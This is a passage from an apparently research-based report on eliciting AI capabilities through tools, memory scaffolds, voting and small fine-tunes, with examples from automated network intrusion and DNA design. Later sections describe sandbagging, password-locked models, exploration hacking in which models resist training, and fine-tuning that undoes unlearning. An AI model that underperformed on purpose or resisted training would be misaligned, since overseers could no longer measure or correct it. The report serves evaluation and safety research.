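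Two OpenAI models have since broken into a simulated network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they did so without human help in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off. The capability Incalmo added to the 2025 models was therefore an early sign of what later models could do, and an evaluator who had tested only the bare models would have missed it.

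### A partial repair in biology

Tools helped models less on a biology design task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests in which models had to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering. The designer has to work out which DNA sequences the plasmid needs, fetch them from databases, join them in the right order and save the result in a standard format.

AISI gave the models web search and specialised biology software. The instructions for the easier version of the test included the database entries for the sequences, while in the harder version the models had to work out which sequences they needed and where to find them. Models released up to October 2025 learned to do the harder search, but they struggled to complete a whole design. One common failure was joining the sequences in the wrong order.

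The tools repaired the model's weakness at finding sequences, which exposed its weakness at putting them in order. A search program can largely take over finding a sequence, because a database entry is the same whatever the plasmid is for. The correct order depends on how all the pieces work together, and the model still had to supply that knowledge.

Even a partial repair can save a person a lot of work. AISI estimates that AI help might cut the time needed to design a plasmid from weeks to days, mainly because models can gather information from many sources and operate the specialised software. Someone who knows how to order the pieces could leave the searching to the model and do the last step themselves.

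The ordering problem may not offer lasting protection, either. *ABC-Bench*, a set of biology tasks for AI systems that can use software, includes designing DNA fragments that join correctly. The best model, xAI's Grok 3, did better on that task than every human expert who attempted it. This does not contradict AISI's result, because the tasks differ, but it makes it risky to assume that models are generally bad at assembling DNA.

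*How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a later check in a real laboratory, where all three runs assembled the DNA. SecureBio cautions that this is a narrow part of what a dangerous project would require and that many practical barriers remain.

### When a tool can replace a skill

A tool can replace a skill only if that skill is separable from the rest of the job. Multiplication is easy to separate because a calculator can work out the total for an order of boxes from the numbers alone, without information about the contents or the buyer. Judgement is much harder to hand over because a model needs it to decide what to ask the tool and whether to trust the answer.

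The interface also has to suit the model. Singer and colleagues tested a version of Incalmo that replaced the five broad tasks with 19 small, ready-made actions. These were much the same actions that Incalmo's own programs used, and the model could still query the database and the route finder. None of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. Besides correct commands, the models therefore needed to give instructions at a level where they could keep track of the plan.

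Toolformer's interface allowed only one tool call per question, so the model could not look up today's date and then use it in a search. Finding out which club a footballer plays for now would ideally take both steps. Current systems remove this limit by letting a model make many calls in a row, without improving any single tool.

The model must also call a tool when it needs one. Toolformer could use a translator for non-English questions. It did so for at least 64% of questions in five languages, but for only 7% of those in Hindi. Similarly, Incalmo's planner often stopped after reaching one critical asset without querying the route finder, which would have shown more paths to explore.

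Engineers can sometimes improve a model's use of tools without further training. Toolformer normally started a tool call only when that was the most likely next output. On one set of web questions, it made a call for 8.5% of the questions and scored 19.3%. When Schick and colleagues changed the software to start a call whenever that was among the ten most likely options, the model made a call for every question and scored 26.3%.

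Forcing a model to call a tool is easy when there is one obvious choice, but harder when the model has to choose among many specialised programs, as it would in biological design. RAND, a research organisation, notes that few tests examine whether AI systems can select and use such programs, and it has built one that begins with choosing the right program for a task. A safety test that provides one suitable tool doesn't measure whether the model can choose the right one, and a test without tools may miss what the model could do with it.

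### Whose skill is it?

A sceptic could argue that the people who built Incalmo deserve the credit for its success. Singer and colleagues wrote specialist knowledge into the programs that carry out each task, so the difficult parts of the attack came from human experts. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tools with these test networks in mind, and that an attacker would need new ones to threaten real networks. On this view, the experiment shows that experts can automate their own work, but provides little evidence of what a novice with a chatbot could do.

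The model did lack the skill, as the sceptic says, but the experts' software could not do the job without a model either. Singer and colleagues also tested Caldera, an established attack program with a library of more than 1,000 actions and no language model. It largely failed on the ten networks and frequently attacked the machine it was running on. Incalmo worked because it combined expert execution with a planner that could respond to what it found.

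Expertise is also much easier to spread once it is in software. A human specialist can help only a few people at a time and may refuse to help a criminal, while thousands of people can run copies of a program at once without understanding how it works. Singer and colleagues made Incalmo's code public because they expect it to help defenders more than attackers, and they told leading AI companies about their results so that the companies could watch for misuse.

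A copied layer can do only what its builders prepared it for. If a network had unfamiliar weaknesses, someone would have to write new programs. Incalmo's design makes these fairly easy to add, because the planner doesn't have to change. Once an expert has written a program, many people can use it.

General-purpose tools may also reduce the need for specialists. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which people tried to solve security puzzles with help from AI models. The help made no statistically significant difference, and they almost never solved the harder puzzles. RAND later gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding assistant, with simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge. It solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

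Part of that improvement came from newer models, so the comparison does not isolate the tool's effect. But nobody had built Claude Code for those puzzles, and a model that can write its own tools requires even less specialist work.

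## Scaffolds that supply memory and reliability

The hypothetical company's model showed poor memory when it repeated steps and dropped earlier decisions, and poor reliability when it built on its own mistakes. Both failures do more damage on longer jobs. A scaffold can address both because it controls what the model reads at each step and what happens to the model's answer.

### What a model can see while it works

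A language model's weights don't change while it works, so its only record of the job is the text in its input. A long job eventually produces more text than fits in the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once, so the scaffold has to leave something out.

The simplest way to shorten a model's input is truncation, which drops the oldest text. Compaction replaces the older text with a summary, usually written by the model itself. The scaffold must also either keep or discard the private reasoning that many models now write before each reply. Retained reasoning is reasoning that the scaffold puts back into the input at later steps. Suppose a model works out that another program looks for a file in a certain folder, and moves the file there. If the scaffold keeps a record of the move but discards the reasoning, the model has no record of why it moved the file and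 may move it back.

Truncating a model's history may do no harm if the model can look up what was dropped. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, gave models short jobs in which they needed a particular fact late on and had to choose it from ten options. In some jobs the model could look the fact up again, and in others it could not. With its full history available, OpenAI's low-cost model gpt-6-luna chose correctly in all 200 jobs of each kind. When the scaffold dropped the older text, the model still chose correctly in all 200 jobs that allowed a second lookup, but in only 15 of the 200 that did not, about as often as guessing would. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same contrast.

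Many jobs leave a record that the model can reread. A programmer's files stay on the disk, and Incalmo's database held what the attack had found. Truncation is harmful when a fact appears only once, or when the model worked it out and never wrote it down.

Asking gpt-6-luna to take notes raised its success rate only from 7.5% to 28.5% in the jobs where it could not look the fact up. The notes contained the fact in 21.5% of those jobs, and the model used it correctly every time. The model was weak at choosing what to write down before it was clear what would matter. Adding summaries to the notes worked better for facts the model had pieced together from clues (92%) than for facts that had appeared on the screen (43%).

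The truncated runs also cost roughly three to four times as much as the runs with full history, even though they used fewer tokens. Providers charge much less for input that repeats the start of an earlier request, and dropping old text breaks that repetition.

A model can also overlook text that is still in its context window. In an example from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a user tells a model never to touch the payments part of a database, but during a later clean-up the model proposes deleting an index from the payments tables. Storing more text would not fix this, because the instruction is still in the model's history.

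### Games that depend on memory

The clearest evidence on memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that tests how well an AI system learns something unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes AI tests, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of what the controls do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules learned in earlier ones, so a player who forgets them has to discover them again.

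People can do this without training. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5%.

Fewer moves earn a higher score. For each completed level, the foundation divides a typical successful person's number of moves by the model's number and squares the result. A model that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 gets 1% for the level, and one that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%. Later levels count for more. Forgetting therefore lowers the score even of a model that eventually wins, because repeating experiments adds moves.

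The foundation's standard harness was deliberately simple. It kept the grids and the model's visible replies, discarded the private reasoning after each move, and dropped the oldest text once the history passed 175,000 characters. If each cell takes one character, the history had room for about 42 grids. The foundation did tell the model in its instructions that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so it could leave itself notes.

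ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings and reasoning logs from the two models. With the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, and the analysis traced their failures to the models' own thinking. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in those tests, so ARC Prize used a separate setup that prompted it to explain its thinking. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. In another, Opus 4.7 passed the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then applied the same theory to the second level and got stuck.

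In July 2026 OpenAI found another cause of low scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol could not see its earlier reasoning, so it had to work out the game afresh at every move (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning between moves and summarized older context (compaction) instead of cutting it off. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

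Lost reasoning could explain some of GPT-5.5's switching between theories, if the separate setup also discarded reasoning. It is a weaker explanation for Opus 4.7's mistake about clicking, because the model kept the same wrong theory from one level to the next.

OpenAI ran this experiment on its own model and recommends that customers use the two settings, so it had an interest in the result. But it already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Tests with the standard harness therefore measured a weaker system than OpenAI's customers were using.

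### The same model at 17.5% and 98%

ARC Prize has since run its own comparison of two harnesses, using a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on games that it keeps private. One was the standard harness, and the other was the Provider Adapter, which retains the model's reasoning and compacts long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's scores for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much private reasoning the model does.

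| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rough cost, standard harness | Rough cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

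At low effort, better memory raised the score by about 80 points and cut the cost by almost half. The score rose steadily from low effort to max with the standard harness, so extra reasoning partly made up for poor memory, but the amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter.

With the standard harness, the model scored higher with no private reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize does not explain this, but it may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

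An evaluator who tested Astra only with the standard harness at low effort would have reported that it learns new games badly. With the same weights but a different program managing its input, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels at max effort. This elicitation gap is much larger than the one METR found between two coding scaffolds.

Weaknesses other than memory had also held earlier models back. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same kinds of memory handling, though that was on the public games, so the scores are not directly comparable. Astra also scored far higher than its predecessors with the standard harness. As in Kremer's product, repairing one skill adds more when the other skills are strong.

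### Which kind of memory helped

OpenAI changed both settings together, so its result does not separate their effects. Lencevicius tried to separate them by changing one part of the harness at a time, running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games.

| Harness | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard: drops old text, invites notes | 9.2 |
| Summarises old text, invites notes | 63.1 |
| Summarises old text, no invitation to take notes | 36.3 |
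| Provider Adapter: summarises old text, retains reasoning, no invitation to take notes | 71.8 |

Without retained reasoning, summaries and notes together closed 86% of the gap between the standard harness and the Provider Adapter. If this result holds more widely, an outside engineer could make most of this repair without access to a provider's special features.

The evidence is thin because each average comes from one run on each of four games, and Lencevicius chose games where the gap was already large. Two runs of the standard harness on the same game scored 58 and 18. Replacing one disputed run would raise the score without notes from 36.3 to 49.7. The large benefit of keeping old text is more believable than the exact share credited to each part.

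Compaction also failed in three runs because the model used its whole output allowance on private reasoning before writing any of the summary, which ended the run. Lencevicius fixed this by raising the allowance.

Some scaffolds store programs as well as text. In *Continual Harness*, Feng, Karten and colleagues let Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro save facts with a confidence rating and write small programs for moves that had worked. A model, called separately, regularly reread the record of play and corrected the stored material. The system scored 20.5% on the public games for $774, while a comparison scaffold called Hermes, using the same model, scored 8.3% for $5,674.

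Hermes completed 70 levels and Continual Harness completed 64. Hermes scored lower because it took about 15 times as many moves as a person on the levels it finished, while Continual Harness took about one and a half times as many. Most of Continual Harness's moves came from its saved programs, whereas Hermes repeatedly wrote similar programs and almost never saved them. The scores on these games measure efficiency as well as success, so a scaffold can double the score without doubling what the model can eventually do.

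### Why ARC Prize kept a bare harness

ARC Prize gave models so little help because it wanted to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It also wanted to measure how well a model copes with something new, as its human testers had done without instructions or tools. An elaborate harness can contain a lot of its builders' intelligence, so the score reflects their work as well as the model's.

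The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people had made. A harness can also overfit less obviously, when its builders adjust it to games they have already seen. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how hired researchers built harnesses while looking at three of the public games, and how the foundation then tested the harnesses on the whole public set.

One of these, from a team at Duke University, let the model write code to search its own record of past moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that the model could read the grids and operate the controls, so neither had been the obstacle, and that a harness built for particular games may not help with others.

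The same caution applies to a result from the chip company NVIDIA (2026), which reported that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from a baseline of 30% to 100%. The baseline matches the 30.2% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which comes from the private games used for verified scores, but NVIDIA's 100% comes from the public games. ARC Prize's April report described the public games as easier than the private ones, while its current testing policy describes them as harder. Part of NVIDIA's gain could come from familiarity with the games, whereas Astra scored 99.9% on games that the public could not practise on.

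ARC Prize now publishes results from both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The standard result is useful for comparing models. For a safety margin, the better measure is what the model achieves with the best memory users can give it. Overfitting is also less reassuring in safety than in a test of general intelligence, because a criminal with one goal may not mind if a scaffold works only for that goal.

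The foundation expects companies to build the best general ideas from harness research into the systems they sell. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers first did this from outside the model, with prompts, and OpenAI later built the idea into its reasoning model o1.

### How small errors add up

A model with a perfect record of its work can still make mistakes. If a job has s steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, the chance of success is pˢ, where p is the chance of getting one step right. This is Kremer's product with the same skill at every step. At 99% per step, a model completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. It completes 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts, and a million steps almost never.

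Small improvements in per-step accuracy therefore let a model complete much longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task. A scaffold that catches nine in ten errors thus lets the model do tasks ten times as long, while raising its per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point.

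Real work departs from this formula in two ways. First, some mistakes do no lasting harm, because the model notices them or a later step makes up for them. In *MASIF* (2026), a study of hidden errors in systems of several cooperating models, the model that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%.

Errors also cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 attempts at software, computer-use and science tasks. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Only 30.5% of the runs with a mistake solved the task, and in 38.5% the model never noticed the mistake. In an example from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a model builds a table without filtering out deleted records, and every later analysis uses the inflated numbers.

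When mistakes cluster, the chance of finishing a long job without any is higher than pˢ, because for the same average accuracy the mistakes fall in fewer runs. But a run that has gone wrong is unlikely to recover on its own, so it is important to catch the first mistake.

An ordinary scaffold does not necessarily make a model more reliable. Rahman and colleagues found that recovery from errors depended on the task and its feedback, not on the agent framework. On software tasks, which return error messages, models often recovered even when their own reasoning had missed the problem. On computer-use tasks with less helpful feedback, models noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. To improve reliability, a scaffold has to add a check that the task lacks.

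### A million steps without a mistake

A system called MAKER adds such a check at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

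MAKER calls the model separately for every move. Each call gives the model a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call. The model doesn't need to remember the earlier moves because the position of the disks contains everything that matters about them.

MAKER also asks for each move repeatedly, counting identical answers as votes, until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It discards replies that are too long or malformed before counting them. Repairing the format would save some calls, but a malformed reply is often a sign of faulty reasoning. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones.

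To calculate how much voting helps, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong vote goes to the same rival answer. The right answer gets each vote with probability p, and the rival gets it with probability 1 − p. Now take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping every vote gives a sequence of the same length in which the rival wins. The original is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped version, and since every winning sequence has such a partner, those are also the odds that the right answer wins. The chance of getting one step right is therefore

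1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of getting all s steps right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, p/(1 − p) is 99, so each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer. The table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of finishing without an error | Average calls per step |
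|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | almost 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

With four times as many calls, a task that would almost certainly fail becomes almost certain to succeed. The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a job 99 times as long would need a lead just one vote larger to keep the same chance of success.

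Splitting the job into small pieces keeps the voting affordable. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, two calls would have to get all 1,000 right to agree on a correct answer, and most calls would contain an error. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps in each call.

The full test used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does no private reasoning and made about one error in 1,000 steps. At that accuracy, requiring a three-vote lead at each step should solve the whole 20-disk puzzle about 99.9% of the time. The system solved it without error. Larger reasoning models would have cost more and were not needed.

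Meyerson and colleagues chose the Tower of Hanoi, which a short computer program can solve without a language model, because the correct move is always known. This lets them measure how reliably a model carries out instructions separately from how well it plans.

### When voting fails

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If p is 0.6, the formula still gives 99% success over a million steps, but this takes a lead of 46 votes and about 230 calls per step. If p is 0.4 against a single rival, requiring a lead of ten votes reduces the chance of picking the right answer from 40% for a single try to less than 2%.

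This condition must hold at every step, and a high average accuracy can hide a step where it fails. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini got most moves right almost every time, but with 12 or more pieces in each block it got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time. Asking again produced the same wrong answer, so extra votes did not help. Working one move at a time failed on puzzles with more than 11 pieces in each block, although the same method had managed more than a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi. The 11-piece puzzle takes only 143 moves.

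Voting also requires errors on the same step to be reasonably independent, and MAKER's were not perfectly so. The first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than chance would produce, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding malformed replies reduced these shared errors, and this reduction mattered more than the small effect on average accuracy.

Pushkin and Abbé found a partial remedy. When the votes on a move disagree, their system asks the model to work several moves ahead from both the current position and a recent earlier one, then counts which move those longer attempts chose at the disputed step. Looking ahead can expose mistakes that don't show in a single move. This let o4-mini solve the puzzle with up to 13 pieces in each block. Different models also found different moves hard, so a scaffold that mixes models might avoid some shared errors.

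Finally, MAKER requires someone to plan the work in advance. People supplied the strategy, decided what counts as one step, and chose a puzzle whose whole state fits in a short line of text and whose answers a computer can compare exactly.

### Which real jobs meet the conditions

Routine clerical work comes closest. Meyerson and colleagues mention tax returns and social benefits among the large processes that societies run. Suppose an office has to check a million benefit claims against written rules. People have already set out the procedure, each step needs only one claim and the relevant rule, and the answer may be a number or a yes or no. Voting could remove most random errors, but it wouldn't help with an unusual kind of claim that the model misreads every time.

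Software development meets some of the conditions, since programmers can split a project into parts and test each one. But two correct programs are rarely identical, so MAKER's exact matching would not work. A scaffold can instead compare whole attempts. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to find mistakes in an agent's work, then used it to choose the best of several attempts. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of computer tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software repairs, without changing the agent. The checker is the difficult part, since six leading general-purpose models could find the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs.

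Research and attacks on defended networks are poorly suited to scaffolds that need a full list of steps in advance, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. Voting might still make parts of such work more reliable. In Incalmo, for example, experts had already defined the five broad tasks, so a scaffold could hold a vote on which to try next. Voting before the system acted would be valuable where a mistake could alert the defenders, but it would help only if the model usually favoured a good choice.

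Models may sometimes be able to supply the plan themselves. In early experiments with multiplying large numbers, Meyerson and colleagues had models divide the problem into smaller ones and vote on the best division. They describe the results as promising, but it is not yet known which real problems models can divide this way.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that this way of working could be safer than building ever more capable models, since each call has a narrow task that people can inspect and restrict. But a model that would refuse a harmful plan might carry out its steps one at a time, because a single step can look harmless. Small models are also cheap and widely available. A test of how long such a model can work alone would be a poor guide to how long a job it could finish for someone who supplied the plan and paid for the votes.

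## Small fine-tunes that bring out or add a skill

Unlike tools and scaffolds, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the model keeps the skill even without extra software around it. How much training this takes depends largely on whether the model already had the skill.

### Bringing out a skill and teaching one

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In supervised fine-tuning, an engineer supplies questions with good answers, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make those answers slightly more probable. Each round of adjustments, called a step, usually uses several examples. Reinforcement learning makes the model's own high-scoring attempts more probable, so it doesn't need written answers.

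Suppose a model was trained on millions of pages of French but always replies in English. Fine-tuning it on a few French replies may be enough to make it answer in French, because French is a latent skill, meaning the model's weights already contain the grammar and vocabulary. The same number of examples would not teach it an absent skill, such as a language that was not in its training data.

A test score may not show which kind of skill is missing. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a latent skill and a model without it can have the same score before training. They propose measuring how much information the model takes in as it trains. For each example, they look at the probability the model gave to the right answer just before training on it. A probability of 1/2 counts as 1 bit, 1/4 as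 2 bits, 1/8 as 3 bits and so on. If ℓᵢ is the figure for example i, and L is the average for new questions after training, the information taken in from n examples is

(ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Two models might start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and end at 0.1 bits after fine-tuning. If the first gets there after three examples, it has taken in 2.7 bits of information. If the second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, it has taken in about 450 bits. The first model's skill was probably latent, while the second had to learn it.

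Experiments show that very little training can bring out a latent skill. According to *Bits That Count*, a few bits from a single example can often bring out much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights, out of a model's millions or billions, can close up to half of the performance gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one. However, a fast early gain does not prove that a skill was latent, because the model may only have learned the format of the answers.

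The distinction between latent and absent skills matters for safety because someone with little data or computing power may be able to bring out a latent skill. Donoway and colleagues expect the barrier to be higher and more predictable when the skill is absent.

### Skills locked behind a password

Researchers can rarely tell whether they have found all of a model's latent skills, because they have no complete list to check against. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by deliberately hiding skills in models. They fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model's answers otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password and compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

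The main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. For tasks with long answers, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

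Training on one task often unlocked others. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the other branches, and some of this transfer occurred even when each subject had its own password. Transfer varied more between subjects in the multiple-choice test. Demonstrations from a subject that had not been locked did not help much.

Recovery failed in two main situations. The first was poor demonstrations. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often stayed well below their own hidden skill level, however many demonstrations they saw. This could become a serious problem if a model's hidden skill exceeds that of any person available to demonstrate it.

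The second was when there were no demonstrations and the model's own attempts were too weak. Greenblatt and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model wrote 640 solutions per round and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the coding skill but worked badly in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that solved almost nothing. If a model solves one problem in 10,000, a round of 640 attempts has only about a 6% chance of containing a correct solution to learn from.

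These locks may have been unusually easy to open because fine-tuning had created them. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained some tiny models with the lock from the start, on a made-up task. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, still a small number.

### When fine-tuning misses a skill

Evaluators can also look for hidden skills with better prompts or with activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model as it runs without changing its weights. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared these methods with fine-tuning. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden skills, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

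Le and colleagues found that steering can work if it sets a key internal value to the right level. In the password-locked model they examined most closely, accuracy stayed low until this value passed a threshold, and then it jumped. Earlier steering had nudged the model's internal values, which could leave this one short of the threshold. Le and colleagues instead set it to the level it has when the model answers honestly. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven models, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning.

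The method needs only two to five pairs of honest and locked answers, but an evaluator may not have an answer they can trust to be honest from a model that is hiding its skills. Because of the threshold, an evaluator could also strengthen the test a little each time, see no change and wrongly conclude that the model is hiding no skills.

Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out a hidden skill. Le and colleagues added a second lock, called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing when the password is missing. Fine-tuning then recovered no more than 19% of the hidden performance. The model still had the skill, since it scored within four percentage points of its original level when given the password.

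A model may also resist training by avoiding the behaviour that would earn a reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow particular strategies for underperforming. These models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones. As with the locked mathematics skill, training could not reinforce good work that the model never produced.

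Researchers built all of these locks on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform, because of their own goals or reasoning. Recovering a skill with a few examples is good evidence that the model already had it, but failing to recover a skill is much weaker evidence that the model lacked it. Supervised fine-tuning is still the most widely used way to look for hidden skills, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

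### Knowledge that was only hidden

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's public model Llama 3. They used a multiple-choice biology test whose questions are harmless but stand in for dangerous knowledge.

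The original model scored 70%, and guessing would give 25%. After unlearning, the best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, so an ordinary test would have suggested that most of the knowledge was gone.

Che and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples. This could undo every method that had left the model otherwise useful, raising scores by more than 30 percentage points. For six of the eight methods, a single step was enough to raise the score by more than 25 points. Fine-tuning largely failed to undo one method, but that method had damaged the model so badly that it often struggled to write fluent text.

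So few examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand test questions. Most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and unlearning had only made it harder to reach. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found even clearer evidence of this. They used circuit breaking to suppress a model's biology knowledge, then fine-tuned the model on general text unrelated to biology. The protection quickly stopped working, although the new text could have taught the model little or no biology.

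Fine-tuning can also help evaluators judge a model whose weights stay private. Che and colleagues compared two kinds of fine-tuning with five prompting methods for extracting knowledge. In 64 of 65 models, the better kind of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompting method. Fine-tuning could therefore give a cautious estimate of what users might extract with prompts nobody has thought of yet. But all 65 models came from the same Llama model, so other models might behave differently.

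### Knowledge the model never learned

O'Brien and colleagues also tried keeping the knowledge out from the start by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed documents related to dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective version passed some of the flagged documents to a small model for a second check. Filtering added less than 1% to training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

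The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards, added after training, had withstood. Fine-tuning on general text did not restore the knowledge either, which makes sense if the models had never learned it.

The attack still took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power. The biology test and its related datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to put together. Their evidence comes from small models and multiple-choice questions.

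Filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was supplied in their input. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with an AI model's help, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstract, but no defence the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract. Retrieval can therefore still repair a capability even when a developer has made fine-tuning much less effective.

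O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine directly, so a model that only repeats what it finds would add little. This point is less reassuring for long projects like AISI's plasmid designs, where a model could save a lot of time by gathering the information.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Keeping track of a long task is probably closer to a general tendency, because no small set of documents teaches it. A developer who relies on a model's poor memory or unreliability for safety could not easily preserve that weakness by filtering the data.

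### Reasoning from 1,000 worked examples

Reasoning is a general skill too, and a small fine-tune can greatly improve it. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a public 32-billion-parameter model. They collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning for each. From these they chose 1,000 examples that were well presented, difficult and varied, and trained the model on them in 26 minutes using 16 graphics processors.

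They tested the result on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition and on a set of PhD-level science questions.

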